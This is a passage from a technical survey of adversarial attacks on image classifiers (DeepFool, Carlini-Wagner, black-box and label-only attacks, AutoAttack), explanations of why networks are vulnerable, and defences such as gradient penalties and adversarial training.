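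DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), uses the formula for the distance from a point to the boundary of a linear classifier. At the current image it replaces every class score f_k with its tangent, so that all the boundaries become flat. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary with class k is then

(f_y − f_k) / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_y‖₂,

where y is the network's original label. The attack moves straight to the nearest of these flat boundaries, recomputes the tangents and repeats until the label changes. In practice it often ends exactly on the boundary, so a final enlargement of 2% pushes the image across.

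The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose class A trails the top score by 2 and class B trails it by 1, but the gradient difference has length 5 for A and 1 for B. The boundary with A is then 2/5 = 0.4 away and the boundary with B is 1/1 = 1 away, so DeepFool moves towards A. For other norms, the dual norm replaces the ℓ2 norm in the denominator, for the same reason that it appears in the first-order lemma.

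On the CIFAR-10 model Network in Network, DeepFool changed images by an average of 2.3% of their ℓ2 length, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took about 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, L-BFGS more than 50 seconds and FGSM 0.18 seconds. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's changes were about 25 times smaller than FGSM's. The comparison somewhat disadvantages FGSM because the researchers used one ε for all images and measured the changes in the ℓ2 norm, which FGSM was not designed for.

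DeepFool is greedy, which means that it always takes the step that looks shortest now, and it may miss a shorter route. It also cannot aim for a chosen label. Carlini and Wagner went back to the L-BFGS formulation, which allows a target t, and changed almost every part of it:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

Z_i is the logit for class i. When κ = 0, f measures how far the target's logit is below the largest of the others, and it falls to zero once the target's logit is the largest. From then on, only the distance term changes the image, moving it back towards the original. A larger κ requires the network to choose the wrong class by a larger margin.

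Carlini and Wagner chose this function after testing seven candidates. Cross-entropy, which L-BFGS attacks had used, was the worst and needed changes about three times as large as the best candidate did. The constant c has to balance the loss against the distance during the whole search, but they measured an average slope for cross-entropy of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. No single c can balance both, because a value large enough to get the search moving near the original image makes the distance negligible near the adversarial example.

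The attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that produces an adversarial example. It writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 without clipping, which can leave a search stuck in a flat region.

In Carlini and Wagner's untargeted comparison on Inception v3, their attack changed images by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. Their ℓ∞ attack always succeeded in moving ImageNet images to a randomly chosen label, with an average change of 0.006, or about one and a half of the 255 steps in pixel value. FGSM reached the chosen label for only 2% of images. When any wrong label would do, both attacks succeeded every time with an average change of 0.004, so one gradient step is often enough against an undefended network. The stronger attacks are worth the extra computation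 when the attacker wants a particular label or the network has a defence. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

### Attacks without access to the gradient

Transfer attacks take the gradient from a substitute model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained the substitute without any labelled data of their own. For digits, the attacker collects a small set of images, such as ten of each digit, and labels them by querying the target model. The attacker trains a substitute on these labels, then makes a new image from each old one by adding λ · sign(J), where J is the row of the substitute's Jacobian for the label that the target gave. The substitute's output changes quickly in these directions, so the target's labels for the new images help locate the decision boundary. The attacker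 queries the target for those labels and trains the substitute again. The set doubles in each round, so 100 images become 3,200 after five. The substitute learned nothing useful from queries with random noise.

The attacker then uses FGSM or any other gradient attack on the substitute to produce adversarial examples. A target network hosted by MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of them. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, although the substitutes there were only logistic regressions. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of the substitute and the target were correlated, and they attribute the attack's success to this similarity.

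Transfer is less effective against robust networks. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with PGD examples made for a separately trained copy, the network's accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% under a direct attack with the same number of steps. Examples made for an ordinary copy of the network had little effect, and accuracy was 86.0%.

If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient. The simplest way is to raise one pixel value by a small amount h, then lower it to h below its original value, and divide the difference between the two losses by 2h. This takes two queries per pixel value, so a single gradient requires 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 301,000 for an ImageNet image. Estimating slopes along random combinations of pixels takes fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) note in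 *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that random elements in the target network can badly disrupt such estimates.

Their own Boundary Attack needs only the label. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong, however different it looks, and walks along the decision boundary towards the original:

1. Start from random noise that the network labels differently from the original image. For a targeted attack, start from any image of the target class.
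2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.

The boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of the random steps should still be misclassified if the steps are short enough. If far fewer are, the attack shortens the steps. It stops when even tiny steps towards the original input give the correct label.

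The results were close to those of attacks with full access. The table gives the median size of the change, converted here to the root-mean-square change per pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Attack | What it uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradient | 0.205 | 0.0050 | 0.0010 |
| DeepFool | gradient | 0.066 | 0.0024 | 0.00027 |
| Carlini–Wagner | gradient | 0.047 | 0.0027 | 0.00047 |
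| Boundary Attack | label only | 0.060 | 0.0024 | 0.00032 |

Label-only attacks need many queries, and later ones mainly try to reduce that number, as *ADBA* (2024) does. Many such attacks look for the direction in which the boundary is closest, and measure the distance in each direction by binary search. *ADBA* avoids most of that work by testing two directions at the same distance. If only one changes the label, the boundary is closer in that direction, and the exact distances aren't needed.

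In the table, DeepFool beat the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the reverse of what Carlini and Wagner had found. Brendel and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with its default settings, and an attack that needs tuning can look weak when someone else runs it without tuning it.

### AutoAttack

The same problem affects tests of defences. A researcher who picks a poor step size for PGD, or too few steps, will conclude that a defence works. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which was designed to remove these choices.

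The core of AutoAttack is Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its own step size. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD soon stops improving at most fixed step sizes, however many steps remain, and cannot adjust. APGD starts with large steps of 2ε to explore the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search becomes finer towards the end. Each update also includes part of the previous one, which steadies the early large steps.

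The loss was the other weakness. Because the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks as a network becomes confident in the right answer, the computer may round it to zero. Anyone can cause this by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which does not change a single label. Carlini and Wagner's margin avoids the softmax, but it still grows with that constant. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by another difference between logits:

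DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all three by 100 leaves it at −0.5. It becomes positive only when the network is wrong.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

| Attack | What it does | Effort |
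|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | raises the loss within the budget | 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted DLR | pushes towards each of nine wrong classes | 100 steps per class |
| FAB | uses linearised boundaries to find the smallest change | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
| Square Attack | tries random changes and uses only the scores | 5,000 queries |

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models this way. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

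The individual results show why one attack is not enough. On a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues, APGD with cross-entropy left an accuracy of 89.48%, while the DLR version reduced it to zero. On a model by Xiao and colleagues, the best gradient attack left 32.34%, the gradient-free Square Attack left 20.44%, and all four attacks together left 18.50%. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. PGD's estimate was nearly correct for this network, about which its inventors had made their conjecture, but far too high for several others.

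### The standard test and recent changes

AutoAttack has become the usual test, although RobustBench also lists a lower accuracy for a model if another attack has produced one. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with one that a program assembles from the same components. Croce and Hein described AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack, and that is still the right way to read its results.

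Recent work on PGD-type attacks has concentrated on the loss. MOS-Attack (Guo et al., 2025) optimises several losses at once. The attack in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) uses two losses in turn. It computes its starting gradient from the cross-entropy, which is effective at the start, then switches to DLR for the main search. An extended version adds a few early steps that push the image away from the class the network ranks tenth.

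Their aim is to match the targeted DLR attack, which is strong but slow because it runs once for each target class. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, the attacks gave these results:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| The same with extra early steps | 67.44% | 275 s |
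| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

The order of the losses matters. A stronger attack leaves the network with lower accuracy, and the extended version brought accuracy to within 0.15 percentage points of the targeted attack's result in about a seventh of the time. It saved less time on some other networks, including one CIFAR-100 model on which the new attack took 5,225 seconds and the targeted one 8,991.

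The improvement is more in speed than in strength. Running the extended attack with the targeted one lowered the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy only to 67.25%, from 67.29% for the targeted attack alone. For networks like this one, changes to the loss and the starting point now change the measured robustness by hundredths of a percentage point, whereas switching from FGSM to PGD changed it by about ten points.

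## Why are the input gradients of trained networks so large?

An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can raise the loss by roughly ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, so attacks on undefended networks work mainly because that norm is large. Some researchers attribute its size to how engineers build and initialise networks, and others to the patterns networks learn from data.

### Many small changes that add up

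Goodfellow and colleagues began by noting that an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so changes below that size should not affect a sensible classifier's output. They can still change the output of a linear classifier substantially if it has enough inputs. Such a classifier computes w·x, and an attacker who adds ε · sign(w) to the image raises every term of that sum. If the weights have a mean absolute value of m and there are n inputs, the output rises by εmn. This rise grows with n, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε. With ε = 4/255 and m = 0.1, it is about 1.2 for an MNIST image and about 236 for an ImageNet image.

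Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nearly linear, so many small input changes can add up to a large change in the output, as they do in a linear model. Engineers choose units such as the rectifier (ReLU), which passes on positive values unchanged, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit along the FGSM direction, a maxout network's logits followed a few straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes ε.

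For comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. The network still misclassified 55.4% of the examples under FGSM with ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions they tried were hard to train.

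"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested two other explanations. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging many networks should remove them, but an ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% under attack. If they arose because classifiers never learn what real digits look like, a generative model should resist them, but the one tested had an error rate of 97.5%.

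### Why the growth is √d and not d

The formula εmn suggests that vulnerability grows in proportion to n, the number of inputs, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call d. They pointed out that this doesn't account for the weights shrinking as inputs are added.

Take a single neuron that computes w·x from d inputs. Before training, the usual practice is to draw each weight at random with mean zero and variance 1/d, which keeps the output at about the same scale whatever the value of d. A typical weight then has size 1/√d, and the attack raises the output by

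ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

The table shows the results for ε = 4/255 and weights of exactly ±1/√d. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the neuron's output before the attack is typically at most about 1.

| Images | d | √d | Worst-case change | Typical change from random ±ε noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.44 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 0.87 | 0.016 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 6.1 | 0.016 |

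The result is the same for other norms if the budget grows with the image so that the typical change per pixel stays constant. Vulnerability would then stay constant only if the gradient's entries shrank like 1/d, but the standard initialisation makes them shrink only like 1/√d.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth occurs in deep networks at initialisation, under these assumptions:

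- A ReLU follows every neuron and blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path through the network crosses a layer twice.
- Each weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. The 2 makes up for the half that the ReLU blocks.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated.
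- Every input value has the same pattern of paths to the output.

Under these assumptions, the ℓ2 norm of each logit's gradient doesn't depend on d, and the ℓ1 norm grows like √d. The depth of the network, the width of its layers and the choice between convolutional and fully connected layers make almost no difference. A larger network has more paths from a pixel to the output, but the initialisation shrinks the weights enough to compensate. The theorem doesn't cover residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. Average pooling makes the gradients smaller than the theorem predicts. Starting with smaller weights would not help, because the signal would shrink towards zero in a deep network.

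Training breaks the assumptions about the weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks experimentally. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with the same number of weights on each size. Doubling the side of an image doubles √d. On test images, the gradient's average ℓ1 norm grew in proportion to √d and the networks became easier to attack, although their clean accuracy did not change. Only strong adversarial training flattened the trend.

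This is good evidence that the large gradients come from the network and not the images, since copying pixels adds no information. A network could average each block of copies, and its gradient would then have the same ℓ1 norm as on the small image, but ordinary training did not produce such a network.

During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap between them widened with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training images, networks may revert to the gradient properties they had before training. Growing confidence may also contribute. From about the fortieth pass through the data, the cross-entropy on test images rose while the error rate kept falling, which happens when a network becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes. The input gradient is large on those misclassified images because the factor 1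 − p is close to 1.

### Why random noise does so little

Adding +ε or −ε at random to each pixel value changes the loss, to first order, by g · δ, where g is the input gradient and δ is the perturbation. The positive and negative contributions tend to cancel, so the change has mean zero and a standard deviation of ε‖g‖₂. An attacker who matches every sign to the gradient instead changes the loss by ε‖g‖₁, which can be up to √d times as large for an input with d pixel values. The ratio is √d when all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, and 1 when only one pixel value affects the loss.

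Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, compared image changes of equal size. On average, four ImageNet networks classified 81.8% of 200 images correctly. Changing every pixel value by +0.02 or −0.02 at random did not affect the networks' decisions. When the signs came instead from attacks averaged over 270 other networks, accuracy fell to 13.2%.

Training on noisy images is a poor defence because random noise almost never points in a harmful direction, so training rarely exposes the network to one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with +ε or −ε added to each pixel at random, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. The error rate was 90.4% with noise drawn evenly from between −ε and +ε, and 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

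### A theorem for convolutional networks

The √d result concerns the gradient at a single input, so it doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. The slope might flatten out before the label changes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that attacks usually succeed on two-class convolutional networks with random weights, where the sign of the output gives the label. For any fixed image with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step of constant ℓ2 length changes the label with probability at least 0.95 over the choice of weights.

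For an image with d values, most of them well away from zero, such a step has a length of order ‖x‖₂/√d. On an ImageNet-sized image, that is about 0.26% (1/388) of the image's own length, times a constant that the theorem does not specify. No general result could guarantee a much smaller step, since even a random linear classifier needs a change of this order.

The core of the proof is short. With high probability, the following hold for some constants a and C:

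1. The network's output is at most a in absolute value.
2. The gradient of the output has a length of at least C.
3. The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the image.

The slope is therefore at least 2C/3 everywhere in that neighbourhood. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. This argument follows a continuous path, but the full proof shows that a single straight step also works.

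The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from one layer to the next, the standard random initialisation and a smooth activation function. The smoothness condition excludes the ReLU, although the paper conjectures that the result also holds for ReLU networks. Earlier theorems covered fully connected ReLU networks, and an earlier result for convolutional networks needed larger changes and gave no method for finding them.

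The theorem doesn't cover trained networks. A random network hasn't learned anything, so its label for an image is no more correct before the attack than after it. The theorem shows that networks are normally extremely sensitive before training, and training would have to remove that sensitivity.

### Attacks confined to part of the input

If the linear explanation is right, it should also predict what happens when an attacker can change only part of an image. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, confined PGD to a random subspace for each image, defined by either randomly chosen pixel values or random directions. They tested networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

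Let r be the number of dimensions available to the attacker as a fraction of the total. The success rate turned out to depend on ε and r almost entirely through the single quantity

ε · r^(1/q), where ℓq is the dual of the norm that limits the attack.

An attacker restricted to a quarter of the pixel values needs four times the budget for the same success rate in an ℓ∞ attack (q = 1), and twice the budget in an ℓ2 attack (q = 2). A linear model gives the same formula. A random quarter of its weights holds, on average, a quarter of ‖w‖₁, which determines how far an ℓ∞ attack can move the output. The success rate fell substantially only when the attacker had less than about 10% of the dimensions.

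Godfrey and colleagues compared this with a theory by Shafahi and colleagues, which attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional data. Its formula does not depend on r for ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks. Godfrey and colleagues did not call the theory refuted, because it rests on a chain of inequalities that could have come out differently. Their own rule fits ℓ1 attacks less well, and it describes random subspaces, whereas a real attacker might choose a more damaging subspace.

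### Predictive patterns that people do not use

The arguments so far explain why gradients are large but not why they point where they do. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the directions come from real patterns in the data. In their framework a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

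- f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means that the feature is correlated with the label.
- f is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image.
- f is a useful non-robust feature if it passes the first test and fails the second.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, including textures too faint for a person to notice. A network that classifies animals may therefore rely on such a texture as readily as on ears and tails. An attacker can then change the prediction by reversing the texture, without altering the ears or tails.

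Ilyas and colleagues tested this by relabelling a training set. They took each image, say of a dog, picked a new class at random, say "cat", and made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network labelled the image "cat". They stored the altered image with that label. To a person, nearly all the labels in the new training set look wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as high as 63.3%, according to Menn and colleagues, where guessing would give 10%. The new network could only have learned what a cat is from the adversarial changes, so those changes must carry information that is true of real cats.

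In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label. The visible content of the images was therefore consistently paired with the wrong class, but the network still did better than chance on the original test set.

A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is less convincing. They built a "robust" training set by altering images until their internal features in an adversarially trained network matched those of the originals. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some robustness, which suggested that the vulnerability had come from the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the altered images.

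People can, however, make sense of at least some of these features. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged 2,700 perturbations of each image, made with 270 networks. A single perturbation looks like noise, but the average often showed a faint negative of the object, such as the outline of a shark. People who saw only the averaged perturbation picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases. Averaging reveals this structure because the noise that hides it differs from network to network.

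### Features packed into too few dimensions

A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores features. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define it in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions. If it stores 100 features, some directions must overlap, and reading out one feature then picks up a little of the others:

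reading of feature j = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all other features i,

where a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its direction, with length 1. The sum is the interference. It is normally small because only a few features are active in any one image. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested that an attacker can make it large by activating many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the target's reading. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

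Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making features rarer in the data leads such a network to store more of them, which increases superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control or directly measure superposition in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, so they used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders had lower errors on robust versions of the network. Gorton and Lewis read this as less superposition, but robust networks might have simpler activity for some other reason.

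Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which they could recompute the correct label after every change to the input. When the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, PGD found almost exactly the perturbations predicted from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When it had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

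Results on real images were weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer before the output. They checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted how each attack affected the logits of the classes it did not target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded at ten dimensions, so something other than overlap between the classes must account for most of their effect there, possibly superposition in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary.

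### Transfer between networks

Initialisation can't explain why an adversarial example made for one network also works on another, so training must align the networks' gradients. Two networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients, and an attack on the first is little better than random noise against the second.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that all networks trained on a task come to resemble the same linear classifier. They made adversarial digits for a maxout network and tested them on a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. When both models being compared got a digit wrong, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's class 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The linear classifier's higher agreement supports a shared linear component, but the hypothesis does not explain all of the agreement between models.

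Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to the data, since two networks that learn the same non-robust features share the same weaknesses. This is compatible with the linear explanation, because the weights of the shared linear classifier would be a pattern learned from the data. The data explanation accounts for the relabelling result more directly than the linear one. It does less to explain why vulnerability grew on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, which contained nothing new.

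Stevinson and colleagues argue that whether attacks transfer between two networks depends on whether the networks arrange their features in the same way. In their artificial task, networks trained on unrelated inputs arranged their features differently in every training run, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred, and when correlations linked all the classes, 98% did.

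Some adversarial examples do not transfer, which is a problem for any account based purely on shared features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Nakkiran had constructed such examples. Crawford and colleagues call them "adversarial bugs", and looked for them by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If a perturbation hardly changes the copies' average output, it exploits a quirk of the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, many of the successful attacks with small budgets were bugs, while attacks with larger budgets mostly changed features that the copies also used. Bugs are also fragile. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, the attacked network gave the correct label for about 86% of the examples built not to transfer, while ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time.

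The feature-based accounts differ on what a network must give up to be robust. If non-robust features are a property of the data, a robust network must ignore some information that predicts the label. Stevinson and colleagues argue instead that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the label. A network with enough capacity to avoid this overlap could then keep the feature and still be robust.

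## How does a penalty on the input gradient work, and how does it relate to adversarial training?

If large input gradients make a network easy to attack, one remedy is to add their size to the loss that training minimises. Drucker and Le Cun (1991) introduced this method as double backpropagation in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, more than twenty years before the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks. They reasoned that a network would read new characters more accurately if a small change to the input caused only a small change in the output. The method did improve accuracy on new characters. It also led to smaller weights, which kept the units in the nearly linear part of their range more of the time.

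Drucker and Le Cun used a quadratic loss, the squared distance between the output and the target. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, restated the method for the cross-entropy and tested it as a defence against attacks. For one image, the objective is

J + (λ/2) ‖∇_x J‖₂²,

where J is the loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor ½ is a convention that some papers leave out. Training minimises the average of this objective over the training images.

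### One training step

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the objective with respect to the weights. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, so the computer has to differentiate twice. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, breaks the calculation into four passes through the network, which make up most of a training step:

1. Forward pass. Compute each layer's output in turn, ending with the loss J.
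2. Backward pass. Work back from the loss to the pixels to get the input gradient, g = ∇_x J. The penalty is (λ/2)‖g‖₂², and its derivative with respect to g is λg.
3. Backward-backward pass. The backward pass was itself a calculation that used the weights, so differentiate that calculation. Start from λg at the pixels and move towards the output. This gives the direct effect of each weight on g.
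4. Forward-backward pass. The weights also affect g indirectly, because the backward pass used the predicted probabilities and the slopes of the units, which came from the forward pass. Carry these derivatives from the output back to the first layer.
5. Add the weight gradients of the loss and the penalty, and update the weights.

In effect, the first two passes form a single network of twice the depth, and the next two are ordinary backpropagation through it.

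Most of the computing time goes into applying each layer's weights, by matrix multiplication or convolution. For a network with M layers, Etmann counts 2M − 1 of these operations per step in ordinary training and 4M − 1 in double backpropagation, which is training with the penalty. With ten layers, that is 19 operations versus 39, so the penalty roughly doubles the work.

### A worked example

Take a logistic classifier with weights w = (3, 4), no bias, and an image x = (0.4, 0.2) that belongs to class 1. The score w·x, which is also the margin here, is 2. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of p = 0.881, so:

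- the loss is −log 0.881 = 0.127
- the input gradient is −(1 − p)w = −0.119 × (3, 4) = (−0.358, −0.477)
- the gradient's ℓ2 norm is 0.119 × 5 = 0.596, and its square is 0.355.

With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.178 and the whole objective is 0.305.

The derivative of this penalty with respect to the weights has two parts:

(1 − p)² w − p(1 − p)² ‖w‖₂² x = (0.043, 0.057) − (0.125, 0.063) = (−0.083, −0.006).

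The first part comes from the backward-backward pass and on its own would shrink both weights. The second comes from the forward-backward pass and raises the margin, which makes the classifier more confident and so reduces the factor 1 − p. In this example the second part is larger, so the penalty makes both weights grow. A penalty on the slope of the loss can therefore fall without the score becoming any less sensitive to the pixels.

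In a ReLU network, each unit has a slope of either 0 or 1, so the gradient of a logit stays the same over a small region of inputs and jumps when a unit switches on or off. Etmann shows that the penalty also jumps in this way as the weights change. Gradient descent still works because the penalty is not flat between jumps, and averaging over a batch of images smooths the jumps.

In a ReLU network, a bias affects a logit's gradient only by switching units on or off, so a penalty on the logits' gradients does not train the biases. Both Etmann and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) point this out. The 2026 paper uses double backpropagation to stop a model from relying on a chosen direction in its internal features. A penalty on the gradient of the loss does train the biases, because that gradient also depends on the predicted probabilities. In the logistic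 example, the derivative with respect to the bias is −0.313.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the training images instead of measuring the slope. Its usual definition is a min–max problem:

minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst perturbation, and the outer minimum is the usual training problem applied to the attacked images. Every practical version approximates the inner maximum with an attack such as FGSM or PGD. Training must repeat the attack at each step because the worst perturbation changes with the weights.

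Goodfellow and colleagues trained the first FGSM version in 2014. They minimised the average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM counterpart:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇_x J), y).

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gave equal weight to the losses on clean and adversarial inputs. This weighting was a first guess, and it worked well enough that no others were tested. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on inputs with random noise had hardly changed it. When the adversarially trained network did make a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

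Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples transfer between the two networks. Examples made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and examples made for the adversarially trained network fooled the original 40.9% of the time. All of these tests used FGSM, the attack the network had trained on, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle stronger attacks.

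Adversarial training also improved accuracy on clean digits. The error rate of a network with 240 units per layer fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer, had an error rate of 1.14% with ordinary training and an average of 0.78% over five runs with adversarial training. Drucker and Le Cun had hoped for the same benefit from their penalty.

For logistic regression, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The worst ℓ∞ change lowers the margin m by ε‖w‖₁, so training minimises

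log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)).

In the worked example with ε = 0.1, the attack reduces the margin from 2 to 1.3 and raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.241. Training against this attack resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues note that adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin inside the loss, so the term has little effect once the margin is large. If the margin were 10, the same attack would raise the loss by less than 0.0001, while weight decay would penalise the weights as much as before. In their experiments on maxout networks, adversarial training worked with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 weight decay of only 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong, and the network was stuck at more than 5% error on its training set.

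### Why the two methods nearly coincide

Let δ* be the change of size ε that raises the linear estimate of the loss most. It raises that estimate by ε times the dual norm of the input gradient, written ‖g‖_*. Substituting this into the average of the clean and attacked losses gives

½ J(x) + ½ J(x + δ*) ≈ ½ J(x) + ½ (J(x) + ε‖g‖_*) = J(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖_*.

To first order, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images is the same as adding a gradient penalty with weight ε/2. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this and described two cases. FGSM training corresponds to a penalty of (ε/2)‖g‖₁, because ℓ1 is dual to ℓ∞. Training with ℓ2 attacks corresponds to a penalty of (ε/2)‖g‖₂, which they identify with double backpropagation.

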